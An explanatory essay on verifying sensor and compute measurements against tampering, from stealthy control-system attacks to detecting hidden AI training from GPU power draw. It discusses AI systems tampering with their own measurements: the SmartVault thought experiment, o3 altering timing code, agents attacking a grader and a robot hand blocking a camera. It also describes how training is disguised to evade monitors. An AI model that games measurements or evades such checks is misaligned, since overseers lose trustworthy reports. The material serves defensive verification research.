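An attacker who can't make sensor readings look exactly normal may settle for making them look almost normal. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) calculated how much harm such an attacker can do by replacing the commands sent to a machine without tampering with its sensors.

They measure stealth by relative entropy, often called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, as does *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020). An attack is ε-stealthy if no test that keeps the miss rate below a fixed limit can make the false-alarm rate shrink faster than roughly e^(−εn) over n readings.

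An attack is strictly stealthy if no test can detect it better than a random guess. Bai and colleagues prove that such an attack can't worsen the controller's predictions, assuming that the machine has no zero dynamics that could conceal interference.

For larger ε the harm is limited but not zero. With one sensor, let u be the extra squared error in the controller's predictions, as a share of the normal variance of the gap between predicted and measured readings. The largest possible u satisfies

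u = 2ε + ln(1 + u).

At ε = 0.001, u is about 6.5%. By the usual rule of thumb, a verifier would need nearly 14,000 readings to bring the false-alarm rate down to one in a million. For small ε, u is roughly 2√ε, so an attacker who makes the attack a hundred times harder to detect still does about a tenth of the damage.

This result doesn't cover Stuxnet's older attack, because that attack changed both the commands and the readings. The result applies to a verifier with uncompromised sensors on a machine that someone else commands, and it is a good reason to protect the sensors first.

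### When five sensors count as one

The counting limits refer to how many sensors an attacker controls, and one break-in may give control of several. Natanz had additional pressure sensors where gas entered and left the centrifuges, which would have shown abnormal pressure during the older attack. According to Langner, the attackers could defeat these sensors with the same tactic because the sensors used "the same products and logic".

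Suppose each of five sensors independently has a 10% chance of being corrupted. The probability that three or more are corrupted, so that most readings are false, is about 0.9%. If all five come from a supplier that has a 10% chance of shipping corrupted software, the probability is 10%. Buying another twenty sensors from the same supplier would not reduce it.

A shared network has the same effect. Fawzi and colleagues count a sensor as corrupted if an attacker controls either the sensor or the link that carries its readings. If five sensors send their readings through one switch, an attacker who controls the switch has corrupted all five.

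If sensors share a power feed, someone can turn them all off at once. When the verifier only needs to know a value, missing readings are easier to deal with than false ones, because one working sensor out of five can still supply the value. But when the verifier needs to confirm that something never happened, a dishonest operator may only need to cut the power at the right moment.

A single act can also falsify the readings of several sensors if they share the same surroundings. An ice pack next to all five thermometers makes them report a low temperature, even though each is working correctly. Verifiers therefore need to count how many separate acts it would take to falsify a majority of the readings. Different manufacturers, separate batteries, separate data links and some distance between the sensors all raise that number. The same applies to the meter that some schemes for limiting computation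 assume is trustworthy.

### Adding random signals to the controls

The verifier can also test whether a sensor is responding to what the machine is doing now. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a method, known as watermarking, that adds a small random signal to the machine's commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. Readings that an attacker recorded earlier can't contain the response.

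For example, a controller might shift a robot arm one millimetre left or right at random, ten times a second. The position sensor's readings scatter by five millimetres, so no single shift is visible. But the verifier knows the sequence of shifts, so it can count each reading's deviation as positive if it is in the direction of the shift and negative otherwise. These deviations average one millimetre for live readings and zero for recorded ones. About 1,250 readings, or two minutes, are enough to reduce false alarms to 1% and misses to one in a million, if the scatter is independent from reading to reading. Smaller shifts would disturb the robot less but take longer to detect.

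This test would have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop if the software performing it had run outside the infected controller. A simpler test for repeating noise would have exposed it too, because real sensor noise doesn't repeat every 21 seconds.

Bharadwaj Satchidanandan and P. R. Kumar extended the idea to sensors that can report anything. Their scheme assumes that the actuators, such as motors and valves, have not been compromised and do not reveal the random signal. They prove that a corrupted sensor that keeps passing their tests can add only a distortion whose long-run average power is zero. This protects a machine against persistent false readings, but it does less to support a claim that the machine never does something, because a false reading that hides one two-second approach to a customer has no effect on a long-run average.

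The assumption that the actuators haven't been compromised is essential. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, if an attacker can interfere with the machine as well as its sensors, adding a secret signal doesn't expose any attack that was undetectable without it. In the linear systems they study, the responses to the secret signal and to the attack add up. An attacker can therefore subtract the attack's effects from live readings and leave the response to the secret signal intact, without knowing what the signal is. They conclude that attackers can do worse than replay old readings.

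Watermarking therefore works best for an honest operator worried about hackers. A dishonest operator has to receive the random commands to carry them out, and it can then calculate what the readings should look like. To use random commands against the operator, the verifier needs a sensor whose readings the operator can't change.

### Challenging the sensor itself

Some sensors, such as radar and ultrasonic distance sensors, send out a signal and measure what comes back. An attacker can fool them by sending a false echo. In 2015, Yasser Shoukry and colleagues proposed a defence called PyCRA, in which the sensor stops transmitting at random moments. Any signal it receives during the silence must come from someone else. They tested it on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed in cars and robots, and on radio tags.

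An attacker needs some time to notice that the sensor has gone silent, and PyCRA assumes that the sensor can catch the false signal before the attacker stops sending it. Suppose the attacker takes 10 microseconds to react. A sensor that takes a reading every microsecond will catch the false signal every time. One that takes a reading every 100 microseconds will catch it in about one silence out of ten, but if the timing varies at random, the chance of missing it 50 times in a row is only about 0.5%. An attacker with faster electronics could escape both sensors. Signal delay can also be used to put an upper limit on how far away a device is.

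PyCRA protects an uncompromised sensor from outside interference. It doesn't help a verifier if the operator has replaced the sensor's software, because the new software controls what the sensor reports while its signal is off.

Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues tried to do without trusted sensors. Their "virtual proofs of reality", also from 2015, use "witness objects", which the verifier prepares and hands to the operator. One kind is a circuit whose output depends on the input and the temperature, in a way that differs from one circuit to the next. Before handing it over, the verifier records its outputs for many inputs at many temperatures, and later sends the operator one of those inputs. If the answer matches the output recorded at 20 degrees, the circuit was at 20 degrees. Rührmair and colleagues demonstrated such proofs for temperature and for the relative position of objects, and proposed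 ways to prove that somebody had destroyed an object.

The scheme needs no secret key at the operator's site and no sealed hardware, but the operator must be unable to copy the object or predict its outputs. The verifier also shouldn't use the same input twice, since the operator could have stored the earlier answer. Querying the object once an hour for a year takes 8,760 inputs. To tell apart ten temperatures, the verifier has to measure each input at each temperature, which means 87,600 measurements per circuit before handing it over.

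The proof covers only the witness object. It can show that the circuit was at 20 degrees, but the operator may have moved the circuit from the server rack to an office. To draw a conclusion about the rack, the verifier has to know that the circuit is still attached to it.

### Signatures and seals

A sensor can digitally sign each reading using a private key, a secret number that it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check that nobody has changed the reading since it was signed. An operator can then carry the data on its own network but can't alter it without being detected.

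The signature by itself doesn't show when the sensor took the reading, so an operator could submit last month's readings again. To prevent this, the verifier can send a fresh random number for the sensor to sign along with each reading. If the sensor also numbers its readings in sequence, the verifier can tell when the operator leaves any out.

A signature proves which device produced a reading only if the private key has stayed inside the sensor and the sensor's software signs only real measurements. Even then, it doesn't prove that the sensor is measuring what it is supposed to measure. A camera will sign a picture of a screen showing an empty café just as it would sign a picture of the café itself. A power meter clamped around the wrong cable will produce validly signed readings for the wrong server.

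Signatures and passwords are also weak against people who have legitimate access. In January 2000 an attacker got into the controllers of a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and a million litres of sewage flooded the grounds of a hotel, a park and a river. Pasqualetti and colleagues cite the case as an attack by an authorised insider, which such methods don't stop. They argue that a protection scheme also has to check whether the measurements are consistent with the physical process. If a sewage pump reports that it is running while the water level behind it keeps rising, the report is suspicious even if its signature is valid.

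To detect physical tampering, the verifier can put the sensor in a tamper-evident housing, a box with a seal that nobody can open and close again without leaving marks. The verifier records the seal's individual pattern, such as random scratches or particles in the material, and compares it at the next visit. This works only if the operator can't reproduce the pattern and inspectors check it. Inspectors discover tampering only when they visit, so if they come every three months, a sensor could give false readings for almost that long.

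Some housings erase the private key as soon as someone opens them. The sensor can then no longer sign anything, and the verifier notices at the next scheduled reading. The housing needs its own battery, or an operator could cut the power before opening it. The housing protects only what is inside it, so a power meter's housing has to enclose the point where the meter is attached to the cable. The verifier also has to check that no second cable supplies the same rack.

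A meter can stop signing because its battery has died or because someone has tried to open it. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand how soon an inspector may visit after that happens, and what the operator may do with the chips until then.

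## AI systems that tamper with their own measurements

An AI system can falsify readings without anyone wanting it to, including its operator, whereas Stuxnet's creators set out to deceive the plant's staff. If developers have an AI system choose whichever actions lead to the best readings, it may tamper with the sensors whenever that is easier than doing the work. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that runs a power plant. To get good readings, it could generate electricity, hack the electricity meters, or buy electricity elsewhere and resell it.

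A system that plans also finds weaknesses that a random fault would rarely hit. Suppose one plan in a million would exploit a flaw in a camera. A system that picked a plan at random would almost never exploit the flaw, but one that compared ten million plans would find about ten that did, and would choose one of them if its footage looked best.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, and the owner sees the diamond only through a camera.

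The system relies on a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera's current picture and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate how good the predicted footage looks, and the system searches for actions whose footage would get a high rating. Some of those actions stop a thief, but others might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. If the footage is the same in each case, the plans get the same rating, and nobody can tell them apart by analysing the footage.

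The predictor contains more information than the footage does. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, it has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", an extra output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The difficulty is in training the reporter to answer truthfully:

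1. People can mark an answer right or wrong only if they can tell what happened. The training examples therefore have to be simple ones, such as attempts at tampering that are obvious on camera.
2. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", puts the predictor's internal picture of events into words. Another, the "human simulator", works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the planned actions, and gives that as its answer.
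3. In the simple examples people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers.
4. Training changes the network to reduce its errors on the examples. Both reporters have the same errors, so the examples don't favour the truthful one.
5. When people can't follow the plan, the answers can differ. After a well-hidden theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

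If training has produced the human simulator, the system is back to choosing plans that fool people.

The argument shows only that training could fail. Training methods favour some solutions over others even when they fit the examples equally well, and Christiano and colleagues accept that direct translation may be the most natural solution for a network to learn. They still reject the method because they want one that works in the worst case. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, which reproduces people's mistakes and so fits those labels better than the direct translator does.

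Better labels help only up to a point. Someone could secretly tamper with the camera and label that example correctly, and training on it would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would still pass. It would then miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands yet.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about an AI system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't give a probability of failure, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal calculations. The paper also describes a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a person. The person can't interpret the laser data,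 so the drone may have a much better idea of what is in front of it, even though both have the same readings. A verifier who receives all the raw data may therefore still know less than the system does.

### Adding more cameras

More cameras help against clumsy tampering. Suppose each attempt to hack a camera succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. With two cameras, there is an 18% chance that exactly one hack works, so that one camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. With ten cameras, the chance that all ten hacks work is only 35%.

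A planning system has less trouble fooling ten cameras at once, because it can predict the footage from all of them before it acts. It would reject any plan that fools only nine. Putting a convincing fake on the pedestal fools all ten in a single step, since every camera correctly records what is there.

Adding a different kind of sensor rules out more tampering plans than adding another camera. With a scale under the diamond, a fake also has to weigh the right amount. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a toy version for experiments, with two cameras that detect only colour and a pressure plate that measures weight. A simulated robot could still defeat all three sensors by pushing diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight onto the plate.

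How much extra sensors help also depends on whether an AI system can alter each reading separately. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* examines this for several machine-learning models that estimate the carbon content of the same soil.

The method in that 2026 paper applies when a single manipulation affects every estimate and each estimate has a different, known sensitivity to it. For example, if one sensor's reading shifts by the size of the manipulation and another's by twice as much, noiseless readings of 23 and 26 imply a manipulation of 3 and a true value of 20. If the manipulator can shift each reading freely, every new sensor adds an unknown along with its reading, so one round of readings can't expose the shifts without further assumptions, however many sensors there are.

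Christiano and colleagues would still install many independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on them, because they consider it dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the system that guards it. Sending an inspector isn't a complete solution either, because in their worst case the AI system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

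Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is somewhat more hopeful about stronger sensors. People can study how each sensor might fail and use other AI systems to look for signs of tampering. They can also reject any set of records that tampering might have produced, without proving that it did. This suits a verifier who can tolerate false alarms. But if a "reading" is whatever ends up stored in a data centre, an AI system that controls the data centre can rewrite the readings of any number of sensors.

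### The 2023 benchmarks

Roger and colleagues produced the first experimental results on detecting measurement tampering from a model's internal calculations. They built four text datasets in which each example comes with several measurements meant to indicate whether some outcome occurred.

| Dataset | Example | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a "robber" may remove a diamond from a list | Three printed checks, of shine, hardness and name | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
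| Generated stories | A story by GPT-4 about an AI system with a profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three checks | The best method improved on the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text with rules for rewriting it | Whether the rewritten text has positive emotions, predictions or a film reference | The best method improved on the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
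| Function correctness | A program with its test cases | Whether the program passes each test | No new method beat the simple baselines |

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they may be wrong. In one untrusted diamond example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code makes the shine and name checks pass, so all three measurements look good. The task is to separate such fakes from real successes without being told which untrusted examples are which.

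The methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements. Most then add a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. One probe learns to recognise untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, in the hope that successful and failed tampering look similar inside the model. Another learns to tell untrusted successes from trusted ones and flags those least like the trusted ones as fakes. A third method erases the information about whether all the measurements look good, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. The fourth retrains the model but leaves out its overall verdict on the untrusted examples where every measurement looks good.

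Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On the diamond programs, the probe for disagreement scored 0.93 with one small model. If the scores of real and fake successes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the fakes would also flag about a third of the real successes. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, and in another that four did.

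The failure on the function dataset may matter more for physical sensors. A program that passes some tests and fails others usually has an ordinary bug, so disagreement between the tests is poor evidence of tampering. Disagreement between two power meters would be poor evidence too if they often disagreed because one of them drifts. Roger and colleagues aren't sure, though, whether the methods or the unrealistic datasets caused the failure.

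None of the four datasets used a physical sensor. No AI system tampered with measurements for its own benefit, since the researchers wrote the deceptive code by hand or had GPT-4 generate the stories. The examples were also fixed in advance, so no system was adapting to evade the detectors.

### Looking for a different mechanism

Two plans can lead to the same predicted footage through different calculations, and the Alignment Research Center proposes detecting the difference. The first step is to take cases in which the diamond really did stay in place and find an explanation of why the predictor's calculations lead to footage of a diamond. Roughly, the diamond's atoms stay where they are, so they reflect light the same way from one frame to the next. For each new plan, a program then checks whether this explanation still accounts for the footage. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames,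 the explanation fails, since the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The check would not require anyone to understand how the theft worked.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no adequate definition of an "explanation" when it made the proposal, and thought that finding explanations for real models might be impossible. It is also unclear whether a program can always tell two mechanisms apart in a reasonable time. ARC illustrates this problem with a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n, for every whole number a. For n = 7 and a = 2, for example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a, so a system that had learned only this test could mistake it for a prime.

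Better tests for primes exist, and the post's author knew of no clearly different mechanisms that can't be told apart efficiently. The author still gave only about a 20% chance that a general rule that such mechanisms can always be told apart is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient program can recognise some kinds of tampering, questioning the AI system won't reveal them either, because training can't produce a reporter that does so.

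*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), one obstacle is that current tools can show which features are active inside a network but not which mechanisms are.

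Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and watch how its errors respond, rather than reading those features. If the model uses the same mechanism for a new input as for a set of trusted examples, its errors on both should rise and fall together. On language models, this method scored at least 0.98 on the same scale as Roger and colleagues' tests. It also worked on models altered to evade detectors that read internal features.

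Most of that evidence comes from backdoors, unusual behaviours that researchers plant in a model and activate with a trigger. Keenan and colleagues use them because nobody can reliably obtain deceptive models any other way. Tampering that arises without planting may be harder to detect. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that researchers had tested earlier methods for extracting hidden knowledge on models that weren't built to resist them.

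Even a reliable detector would mainly help an honest operator. Keenan and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, which an operator may refuse to hand over. If the operator runs the detector itself, the verifier receives only the operator's own telemetry. A verifier with access to the weights would still have to confirm that they came from the model that was running.

### Software tests and physical sensors

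AI systems have already tampered with software measurements. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had interfered with the code that timed a program it was asked to speed up. Elapsed time is a physical quantity, but the model only had to change software to falsify the measurement. OpenAI's agents also reportedly tried to compromise the grader, which was software too, during the Hugging Face attack.

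The evidence for tampering with physical sensors is much weaker. The vault is imaginary, and the detection studies used text, images and planted behaviours. In the closest case, in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge video clips of it. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. This shows that training on what a camera records can produce tampering, but not that an AI system has ever falsified the readings of a real camera or power meter.

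The software cases are stronger evidence that AI systems could alter stored sensor readings than that they could tamper with the sensors themselves. Once a meter's readings are in a file, changing them is a software attack, and agents that can break into another company's servers might manage it. Moving a meter's clamp to a different cable would take a robot or a person's help. But an AI system running on monitored chips can affect a meter's readings without reaching the meter, because its computations determine how much power the chips draw.

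## Identifying what AI chips are running from their power draw

A verifier can try to use a chip's power draw to work out what the chip was computing. Three studies from 2026 tested this on real GPUs, looking at whether power draw reveals the type of work, such as training or inference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) addresses the amount of work instead.

### Why training and inference draw power differently

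When a model answers a question, the chip runs a forward pass, multiplying the input by the model's weights layer by layer until it reaches an output. A training step also starts with a forward pass, but the chip then runs a backward pass, working back through the layers to calculate how changing each weight would change the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) call this a fundamental constraint because an operator can't avoid it while still updating the weights.

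The extra energy doesn't identify training by itself, because a chip that runs inference on three times as much text uses about the same amount. In 101 of the 286 non-training configurations that Rahman and Tajdari examined, the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training, though many of the 286 were chosen because they resemble training. The verifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

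Each training step ends with an optimizer update, which inference doesn't have. During the update, the chip reads the weights, applies the corrections from the backward pass and stores the results. It does little arithmetic for each number it moves, so its arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting for memory, and the current dips.

The current also drops for other reasons. An idle chip draws little, and serving users has two phases that load the chip differently. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one forward pass, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and memory limits its speed. A classifier has to distinguish the dip at the end of a training step from all of these.

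### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. The coil is a loop of wire in which a changing current in the cables induces a voltage. It doesn't register steady current, so it can't measure average power draw, but its signal gets quieter when the power draw dips.

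The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, taking about ten million readings a second. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, that ran each of four tasks ten times: inference and three ordinary kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and leaving the GPU idle.

A program first reduces each recording to 30 numbers. Of these, 22 describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and eight describe its rhythm, such as how often the chip switches between busy and quiet. None depends on the overall size of the signal. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, then classifies the recording as AI work or other work. If the result is AI work, a second one classifies it as training or inference.

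Gargiulo and Kulp divided the recordings into five groups, keeping all the recordings of any one model in the same group. Recordings of the same model doing the same work look much alike, so training the classifier on some of them and testing it on the others would prove little. They trained the classifier on four groups and tested it on the fifth, using each group as the test set in turn. They repeated this with four different divisions and two random seeds, then averaged the results.

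The classifier correctly labelled 97% of recordings of models it hadn't learned from. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time, since 510 of the 930 showed training. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also report a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. The F1 score for each class combines the share of its recordings that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct, and the macro average gives the three classes equal weight. Labelling every recording as training would score about 0.24.

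The high sampling rate mattered little. Almost all of the signal was below 20 kHz, and the phases of a training step differed most below 200 Hz. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the number of readings by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 a second, accuracy fell only to about 95%. Even that reduced rate is far higher than an ordinary power meter's.

A more serious limitation is that all the inference in these recordings resembled prefill. None of the models generated an answer, so the 97% doesn't show how well the classifier would do on a GPU serving users.

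### Training in disguise

An operator who knows about the probe could alter training so that it looks more like inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four such disguises on all 17 models, which gave another 680 recordings. They tested each disguise on a "hardened" classifier trained on the other three, since a real operator might use a disguise that the verifier has never seen.

| | Detected without any examples of disguises | Detected with examples of the other disguises | Training speed lost |
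|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% | none |
| Disguise A | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Disguise B | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Disguise C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Disguise D | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Disguise D, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals over the 17 models. The speed losses are the lowest and highest among four models.

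The added rule relabels a recording as training if it contains a brief, deep dip made up mostly of low frequencies, like the dip an optimizer update produces. The classifier's 30 numbers describe the whole five seconds, so one short dip barely changes them, but the rule checks for the dip directly. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it raised no new false alarms on their recordings of inference and non-AI work. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, it raised some new false alarms. They also designed the rule after seeing which disguise the classifier missed, so the 98% doesn't predict how well the rule would work against an unanticipated disguise.

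A training run that loses 28% of its speed takes about 1.4 times as long on the same chips, and one that loses 69% takes about 3.3 times as long. An operator with plenty of spare chips might accept that. Gargiulo and Kulp don't claim to have found the disguises that slow training least, and they recommend looking for better ones.

### What forged telemetry does to a classifier

Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report about themselves, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. This doesn't noticeably slow the chip down and needs no probe or other extra equipment, so they could cover far more hardware. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, in machines ranging from a laptop to servers with eight data-centre GPUs.

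Their classifier, also a random forest, correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows in which no training took place, so most of its alerts would be false if violators were rare.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then let the classifier learn from them, ending with 20 families of disguise. When the classifier had examples of every family except the one being tested, it detected 92.2% of disguised training on average. Its lowest detection rate was 42.6%, for a disguise designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. Once it had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

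Gargiulo and Kulp compare this 42.6% with the 48–88% they achieved on a similar disguise, and suggest that the probe's faster readings make hiding harder. The comparison is weak because the two studies used different models and recording lengths. The probe's bigger advantage is that its readings don't pass through the operator's software.

If an operator can replace the telemetry with readings from a day of permitted work, the classifier receives exactly what a compliant GPU would have sent. No classifier can then do better than guessing, however many examples it was trained on.

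Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't do this. They list three protections this would require: a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with, signatures that also prevent the operator from resending old readings, and a check that the monitoring software is genuine. They leave building these to others, so the 98.2% figure applies only if that work succeeds.

An independent power meter can catch some of what telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared 13,571 pairs of readings from the plug and the GPU. During ordinary work, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 W for each extra watt the GPU reported. Some disguises also made the computer's main processor, which the GPU's telemetry doesn't cover, work much harder. The computer then drew 180 to 230 W more than the GPU reported, compared with 68 to 80 W more during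 ordinary AI and scientific work. An operator who forged the GPU's power readings would also have to keep them consistent with the plug's.

Rahman has since proposed further tests with independent sensors. The budget in the Manifund funding request *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* includes a current probe, microphones, a thermal camera and magnetic sensors.

However, independent sensors take more work to run. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe requires physical access to each GPU, and they expect the authority would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

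### Checking the current against declared work

Both classifiers need examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested an alternative that Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart had described earlier. The operator declares every kind of work the GPU will do, and the verifier records the current during that work. If the current later differs from those recordings, it raises an alarm. To avoid detection, hidden training has to look like the declared work, which is harder than not looking like training.

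Kimpson used the same kind of probe on an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, with one small model of 168 million weights. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of this work, without any examples of model training. The method divides recordings by random splits and scores those that are easy to separate from the rest as unusual. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold on separate recordings of declared work, so that 5% of their five-second windows exceeded it.

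The method flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under each of five kinds of disguise. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that started an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference on the test day, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes each, although an earlier alarm was still on at the start of 47 of them. New alarms started after a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

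There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time. It generated text for less than half an hour. That period had no false alarms, but it was too short to rule out a rate of about six an hour.

The verifier's reference recordings are the weak point. When they contained only decode, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the verifier can see that something is wrong.

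Kimpson's second mistake was to leave idling out of the recordings that the isolation forest learned from but keep it in those used to set the threshold. The forest then scored idling as so unusual that the threshold ended up above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms, so it would have appeared to the verifier to be working.

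Training during the reference recordings can have the same effect. The threshold is the score that 5% of the reference windows exceed, so it rises to the level of training once about 5% of those windows contain training. The verifier therefore has to make sure that the operator trains nothing during the recordings, which it can't yet check. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a template have a similar problem, because they first have to show that the template is authentic.

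The verifier can test a monitor that raises no alarms by openly running some training on the GPU. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of such training, so one test would have exposed it. But another monitor, whose alarm threshold was set using recordings that contained training, flagged more than 99% of open training and still missed one hidden run completely. The test therefore has to use training that resembles the declared work as closely as hidden training would.

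Even a correct alarm shows only that the work doesn't match the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a training run that discarded every update, so the model never changed. Someone has to investigate each alarm to find out what the GPU was doing.

### Other days and other chips

A reference can go out of date quickly. In an exploratory test, Kimpson made references from about four minutes of decode on a single day. Using them, the method flagged an average of 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of windows from the rest of the same run. Recording the reference over several days helped, but the main study covered only a few days, one GPU and one small model. An operator that serves many models would have to declare far more kinds of work, and Kimpson didn't test how well the method works in that case.

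Classifiers trained on examples don't transfer reliably either. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on the new recordings, which also came from an H200 but used a different AI model and sampling rate. The hardened classifier caught all three hidden training runs but labelled all declared prefill windows as training. The version trained without examples of disguises labelled only 2.4% of them as training, but it missed one hidden run completely. The rebuilt classifiers were less accurate than the originals even on the original recordings, which may explain some of these errors.

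Classifiers seem to work better on unfamiliar chips when they are trained on more types of GPU. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs, while Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, trained on eight types of GPU, was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. However, their test held back only the type of GPU and not the workloads, so the classifier may have seen the same workloads on other chips. All the chips came from NVIDIA, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the classifier would be on chips designed by Google or Huawei.

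### Racks that smooth their power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs, which together produce a power signal that a single GPU doesn't. They all compute at the same time, then exchange results before the next step, and their power draw drops during the exchange. An H100's draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth out the drop. By contrast, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that on a single A100, the training cycle changed a draw of about 370 W by only a few watts.

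A meter on the power supply to a whole building might be enough to detect training on many GPUs. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre in which the training cycle repeats about once a second, while inference for many users has no common rhythm. They wrote a program that follows the training rhythm as it drifts. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms on 1% of compliant periods. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, which cover about a whole cycle, detection fell to 32%.

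The study also simulated ways to disguise training. The most effective one escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but in small-scale training it took 93% more compute to reach the same result. All the power readings came from a mathematical model, and nobody has checked its inference component against measurements. Some permitted work, such as processing documents in large batches, may also draw power in a regular rhythm and set off the detector.

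Power swings of this size strain the electricity grid, so data centres have begun to remove them. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies whose capacitors store 65 joules per GPU. The capacitors charge while the GPUs draw little power and discharge while they draw a lot.

Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 W for 0.7 seconds and 700 W for the remaining 0.3 seconds of each cycle. Its average draw is 910 W, so an ideal energy store has to supply 90 W for 0.7 seconds, or 63 joules, to make the load look flat from outside. A 65-joule store would be just large enough. If the draw fell to 200 W instead of 700 W, flattening the load would take 168 joules, so a 65-joule store would leave some of the cycle visible.

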